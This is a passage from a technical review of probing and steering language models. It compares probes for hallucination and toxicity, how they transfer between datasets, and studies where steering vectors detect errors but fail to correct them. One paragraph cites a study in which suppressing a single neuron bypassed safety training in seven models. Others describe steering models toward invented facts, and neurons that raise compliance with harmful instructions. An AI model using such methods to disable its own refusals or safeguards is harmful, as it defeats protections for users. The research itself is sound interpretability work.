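Dataset artefacts and differences between kinds of hallucination probably both contribute to the failures on these benchmarks, but the evidence for artefacts is stronger and more direct. The rule that flags business descriptions accounts for most of ReDeEP's score, even though it doesn't check for hallucination. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu kept HaluEval's questions but had the model write its own answers, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Cheang and colleagues found large differences between associated and unassociated errors with the format held fixed, which supports the view that different kinds of hallucination also matter.

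If a common signal exists, training on many datasets should help a probe find it. The *DRIFT* detector did well on all four of its question sets, but it was trained on all four together, so this result doesn't test transfer. Even some labelled data from the new domain may not be enough. When Lee and colleagues adapted probes for Mistral-7B with 500 examples from the target dataset, the AUROC averaged 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained fully on that dataset.

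### Whether toxicity transfers better

Sahoo and colleagues trained a toxicity probe, a logistic regression, on activations from 7,000 news-site comments, half of them toxic. They then tested it, without retraining, on held-out comments whose activations they had perturbed. At a perturbation of σ = 0.02, the AUROC fell from 0.85 to about 0.50. The probe's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so it was a poor sign that the probe had stopped working.

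The drift is synthetic. Each activation z has length 1, and the main version adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every dimension, then rescales the result to length 1. Sahoo and colleagues describe σ = 0.02 as a change of about one degree. But the noise accumulates over the smaller model's 896 dimensions, so its typical length is

0.02 × √896 = 0.6,

which turns the activation by about 31 degrees. That is a large disturbance, and it's not surprising that a probe suffers.

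Another version adds the same vector to every activation. Before rescaling, this shifts all the probe's scores equally and can't change their order, so the AUROC should barely move. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that it collapsed about as badly as with random noise, which the printed formula doesn't explain. They also warn that real model updates may behave differently. The study that compared probes with text classifiers on XSTest reports that linear probes do transfer from base models to distilled ones.

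Sahoo's experiment doesn't involve a second dataset, so it can't show whether toxicity transfers better than hallucination. There is little other evidence. The XSTest probes did worse on OR-Bench but stayed above chance, and the learned methods that Shi and colleagues trained on other data worked well on ToxiGen. *LifeTox* (2023) reports that a model with 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned to recognise toxic life advice, outperformed GPT-3.5 on other toxicity datasets, but that detector is a full language model rather than a probe. *CausalDetox* (2026) transfers vectors between toxicity datasets to change what a model writes, which doesn't measure detection.

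Researchers have tested transfer far more often for hallucination than for toxicity. In the published results, hallucination probes also perform no better than chance more often, but no study seems to have compared the two in the same transfer test, so the difference could come from the choice of datasets.

Toxicity probes can be expected to transfer more easily than hallucination probes. Insults use much the same words in news comments as in messages to a chatbot, so even a probe that detects only vocabulary can transfer. Hallucinations have no distinctive vocabulary, and the cues that identify ChatGPT's false answers in HaluEval may be absent from another dataset. Successful transfer is therefore weaker evidence of understanding for toxicity than for hallucination. Mathematical notation also varies little between datasets, but Kisako and colleagues' equation classifier labelled every school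 word problem as ordinary language.

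## Steering experiments: whether the separating direction controls behaviour

A transfer test changes the text and leaves the model alone. Steering changes the activations while the model is running and checks whether the output changes too. The simplest method takes the difference-of-means direction v = μ₊ − μ₋ from labelled examples and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream at one layer:

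h ← h + αv.

With α = 1, this moves the average negative example to where the average positive example was. A negative α pushes the other way.

Steering tests more than a probe does, because a direction can separate two classes without affecting the model's behaviour. For example, if a model's wrong answers mostly concern obscure people, a direction that tracks how obscure a name is will detect errors well. But shifting the activations for an obscure name towards those for famous names won't give the model a birthplace it never learned.

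In a simplified model, the strength of some behaviour, such as refusing, is y = g · h for some direction g. Steering then changes it by

Δy = α (g · v) = α ‖g‖ ‖v‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between v and g. A probe's AUROC doesn't depend on g at all. Real models aren't linear, so the formula is only a rough guide for small changes.

### Better separation usually means better steering

Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat with v on the 36 behaviour datasets and measured how much this raised the score of the desired answer, the one that shows the behaviour, relative to the other answer. Datasets with a higher d' had larger average effects and fewer examples on which steering made the desired answer less likely. This happened in about a third of all examples, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets.

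Braun and colleagues also built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some of which included instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet no kind of prompt clearly produced vectors that steered better than the others. Nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore steer the same behaviour about equally well.

The link between separation and steering also holds in newer models. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested six models on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio with the same formula as the trace Fisher ratio F. Its correlation with steerability was r = 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model, and 0.74 overall after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

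Some of this correlation may come from how Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability, as the change in answer scores per unit of α. In the simplified model, this change is ‖g‖ ‖v‖ cos θ, while F has ‖v‖² in its numerator. If they added each vector at its natural length, as is usual, a longer v would raise both steerability and F even if its direction were no better. Braun's effect sizes have the same problem, because the vectors were shorter for the less steerable behaviours. Length is less likely to explain the backfiring results, since it changes the size of an effect but not its sign.

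Bhattarai and Alhanai also created artificial activations with a known true direction. F had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference of means recovered that direction. This supports the idea that noisy data produce poor steering vectors. But the artificial classes differed in only one way. Real classes may also differ in wording or topic, so a direction that separates them well could still be the wrong one.

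### Choosing a layer by d'

*Sweep Less, Steer More* tuned α separately at each layer, so the vector's length matters less there. It steered three models towards five behaviours, including hallucination. Searching 22 layers at five strengths takes 110 runs per behaviour, while searching only the three layers with the highest d' takes 15. In multiple-choice tests, the three-layer search recovered a median of 97% of the best layer's improvement. The single layer with the highest d' recovered 83%.

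The hallucination questions contain false premises. For example, one asks how the judges scored the paella in a cooking contest called the Treaty of Tordesillas. One of its two answers corrects the premise, and the other invents scoring criteria. The vector pushes the model towards the second kind of answer, so a higher number in this table means more hallucination.

| Model | No steering | Layer with highest d' | Best of top three by d' | Best layer overall |
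|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

In all three models, steering a single layer fell further short of the best result for hallucination than for any other behaviour. Steering three layers closed the gap in Qwen. Each test set had only 50 questions, so the remaining gap in Llama is seven answers.

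Poor separation can't explain the shortfall for hallucination, where the highest d' was between 5 and 6. For survival instinct, the highest d' was below 2, yet steering at that layer came within 0.04 of the best layer's result. When d' is above 5, the classes hardly overlap, and a further increase may be a poor guide to where the model still uses the information.

Steering towards hallucination also worked in free text. The researchers told each model either to invent facts confidently or to keep to verified ones, and used the difference between the average activations of the two sets of responses as the steering vector. GPT-4o-mini scored each steered response for hallucination on a scale of 0 to 5, which the researchers rescaled to 0–1. At the best layer, the vector raised the average score from 0.15–0.28 to 0.86–1.00. However, inventing facts on request is different from making a mistake,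 so the vector may represent playing a part. The experiments also don't test whether subtracting the vector makes ordinary answers more accurate.

The researchers then tested whether an activation's position on the difference-of-means line shows if steering worked on that example. They used the midpoint between the class means as the cut-off and measured agreement with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The coefficient was 0.96 to 1.00 in the multiple-choice hallucination test. In free text, with the averaged vector, it was 0 for Gemma and Qwen, and undefined for Llama because every steered response counted as a hallucination.

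A coefficient can be exactly 0 when every response falls on the same side of the cut-off. The positions might still rank the responses usefully, which AUROC would show.

This failure occurred even with high separation in training. When the researchers took the activations just before the response, d' for hallucination reached 14 to 17, but the coefficients were only 0.00 to 0.18. The two classes had different instructions in their prompts, so wording alone could separate them, as in Hsu and colleagues' tasks.

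### Errors that probes detect and steering doesn't correct

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to correct wrong answers to trivia questions in seven models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. Their probes had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73. They added the difference of means at the probe's best layer just before the answer began, in both directions and at three strengths. No wrong answer became correct in any model.

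This was a demanding test because v is the same for every question, so it can't contain the particular fact the model is missing each time. At most, it could help a model give an answer it already has, as in the commitment failures Yeom and colleagues describe. GPT-2 Small answered only 13% of the questions correctly, so it probably had few correct answers that steering could bring out.

The exact zero is harder to explain in Qwen, which got 64% right and so left about 180 wrong answers. Roy and colleagues report that the rate stayed at 0% even when the model sampled its answers at random, though chance alone should have corrected a few. If each wrong answer had a 2% chance of coming out right, the probability of no corrections in 180 would be

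0.98¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.03.

The intervention or the scoring may therefore have been faulty. A positive control, such as a vector already known to change the output, would help rule this out.

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied four models on medical questions. Their probes had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. They then steered the models using the neurons most associated with hallucination, the main direction of variation and the difference of means. Targeted steering did not differ significantly from the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and steering more strongly didn't improve correctness.

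Some of these tests could hardly have found an effect. Llama-3.1-8B gave only 89 wrong answers on one dataset, so the fifth that Vankadaru and colleagues held out for testing contained about 18 of them. The shift of 0.012 is also very small, and an intervention that barely changes the answers shows little about whether a larger change would make them more accurate.

The detection scores also depend heavily on the mixture of datasets, as they did on RAGTruth. Meditron-7B, a medical model, was wrong on 74% of the questions in one dataset and 5% in another. Ranking questions only by their dataset would give an AUROC of 0.77 for this model, and the probe scored 0.80. Within the two sets of exam questions, Meditron's detectors scored only 0.61 and 0.58. For Llama, the same ranking would score 0.67 and the probe scored 0.86, so Llama is a much better example of a model whose errors were detectable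 but not controllable.

Redundancy could explain why changing selected neurons had so little effect. A probe on 500 random neurons from the same layer did almost as well as the best probe, so many other neurons carried the same information. Redundancy within the layer is a weaker explanation for why the difference-of-means vector failed, because that vector changes the whole layer at once.

### Two directions 83 degrees apart

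A model can more easily decline a question than supply a fact it lacks. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studied declining with questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A probe on Gemma 2-2B separated these from questions about real things with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards, but the model still usually made up an answer.

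They built two directions from the vectors that the output layer uses to score each token:

| Direction | Tokens added | Tokens subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. In four models it was between 0.12 and 0.20. Galeone and colleagues treat this consistency as a sign of how language models separate detection from action.

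The word lists alone could produce most of that number. "I" is on the positive side of both directions and "The" on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If all the token vectors had the same length and were perpendicular to each other, the similarity would be

(1 + 1 − 1) / √(10 × 8) = 0.11.

Real token vectors aren't exactly perpendicular, but different lists could clearly have given a different angle.

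The angle is also a poor guide to how well a direction controls behaviour. In the simplified model, a vector at 83 degrees to g has 12% of the effect of an aligned vector of the same length, but adding it at greater strength can make up the difference. In practice, adding the detection direction cut invented answers from about 70% to about 40%, with no false refusals on 50 real questions. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle doesn't predict how steerable a behaviour is.

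Their result for the difference of means is stronger evidence that a direction can work for detection but not for control. That direction also separated invented from real things perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more.

They then rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal and tested it on new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. But they don't report how the unrotated direction performed on the same questions. In an earlier test at the same strength, with 20 invented things, the model refused 17 times with the unrotated direction and 18 times with the rotated one, so the rotation may have contributed little to the improvement.

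For comparison, Galeone and colleagues tested whether Gemma wraps JSON output in code-block marks. One direction both detected this behaviour and, when added, stopped it in every test. They built the direction by subtracting the output vector for the code mark from the one for JSON's opening brace. Adding it therefore directly favours the brace, and that single token can settle the format of an answer, though not whether the answer is true.

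### Cases where detection and control go together

The same neuron may both detect harmful requests and control how a model responds to them. Galeone and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, in which suppressing one neuron was enough to bypass the safety training of seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. That neuron reportedly detected harmful prompts about as well as an 8-billion-parameter version of LlamaGuard.

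Training could explain the difference from hallucination. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which encourages a link between recognising harm and one action, refusal. No equally simple action corrects a false answer. But the neuron controls refusal, so this result isn't evidence that one neuron controls whether a model's own writing is toxic.

Some neurons associated with hallucination also affect behaviour. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish correct from wrong trivia answers using very few neurons. It used at most 0.035% of the neurons in each of six models and was 70% to 84% accurate, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. This is consistent with the medical study, where selected neurons also did better than random ones when the sets were small.

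Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and obey harmful instructions, though the increase wasn't steady in every model. Gao and colleagues interpret the neurons as promoting "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. These results are good evidence that the neurons affect behaviour, but the four tests measure compliance, so they don't show that suppressing the neurons corrects wrong answers.

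CASAL, a method from October 2025, trains part of the model instead of adding a vector each time the model runs. The training widens the gap between the model's activations on questions it can answer and on questions it can't, so that it learns to decline the ones it can't. This is evidence against a general separation between detection and control, because training on an internal difference can change what the model does. It also suggests that training can strengthen the connection between the two even if it is weak at first.

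The successful interventions changed whether a model accepted a premise, complied or declined to answer. The two that clearly failed were meant to correct wrong answers. This difference in goals may explain much of the apparent conflict between these studies.

### What a failed intervention proves

A failed intervention shows only that a particular change, at a particular layer and strength, didn't produce the intended result. The activations may still contain information about errors, and the failure doesn't make a probe any less accurate.

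A model may still use the information even when a steering experiment fails. It may have used the information in an earlier layer, or other directions may also carry it. For example, Galeone and colleagues removed the detection direction from Gemma's activations, and its next-token prediction for Norlandia hardly changed. But many other directions also separated invented from real things, so removing one would have left most of the information in place.

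A large enough steering vector can force a behaviour that the model normally produces in another way, just as adding the output vector for a word makes that word more likely. Successful steering is therefore limited evidence that the model normally uses the direction. Adding random vectors of the same length is a useful control, because it shows whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect.

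A fairer test of correction would use errors on questions the model can answer, like those Simhi and colleagues collected. If a vector changed the output but did not restore the right answers at any layer, that would be much stronger evidence that the direction detects these errors without controlling them.
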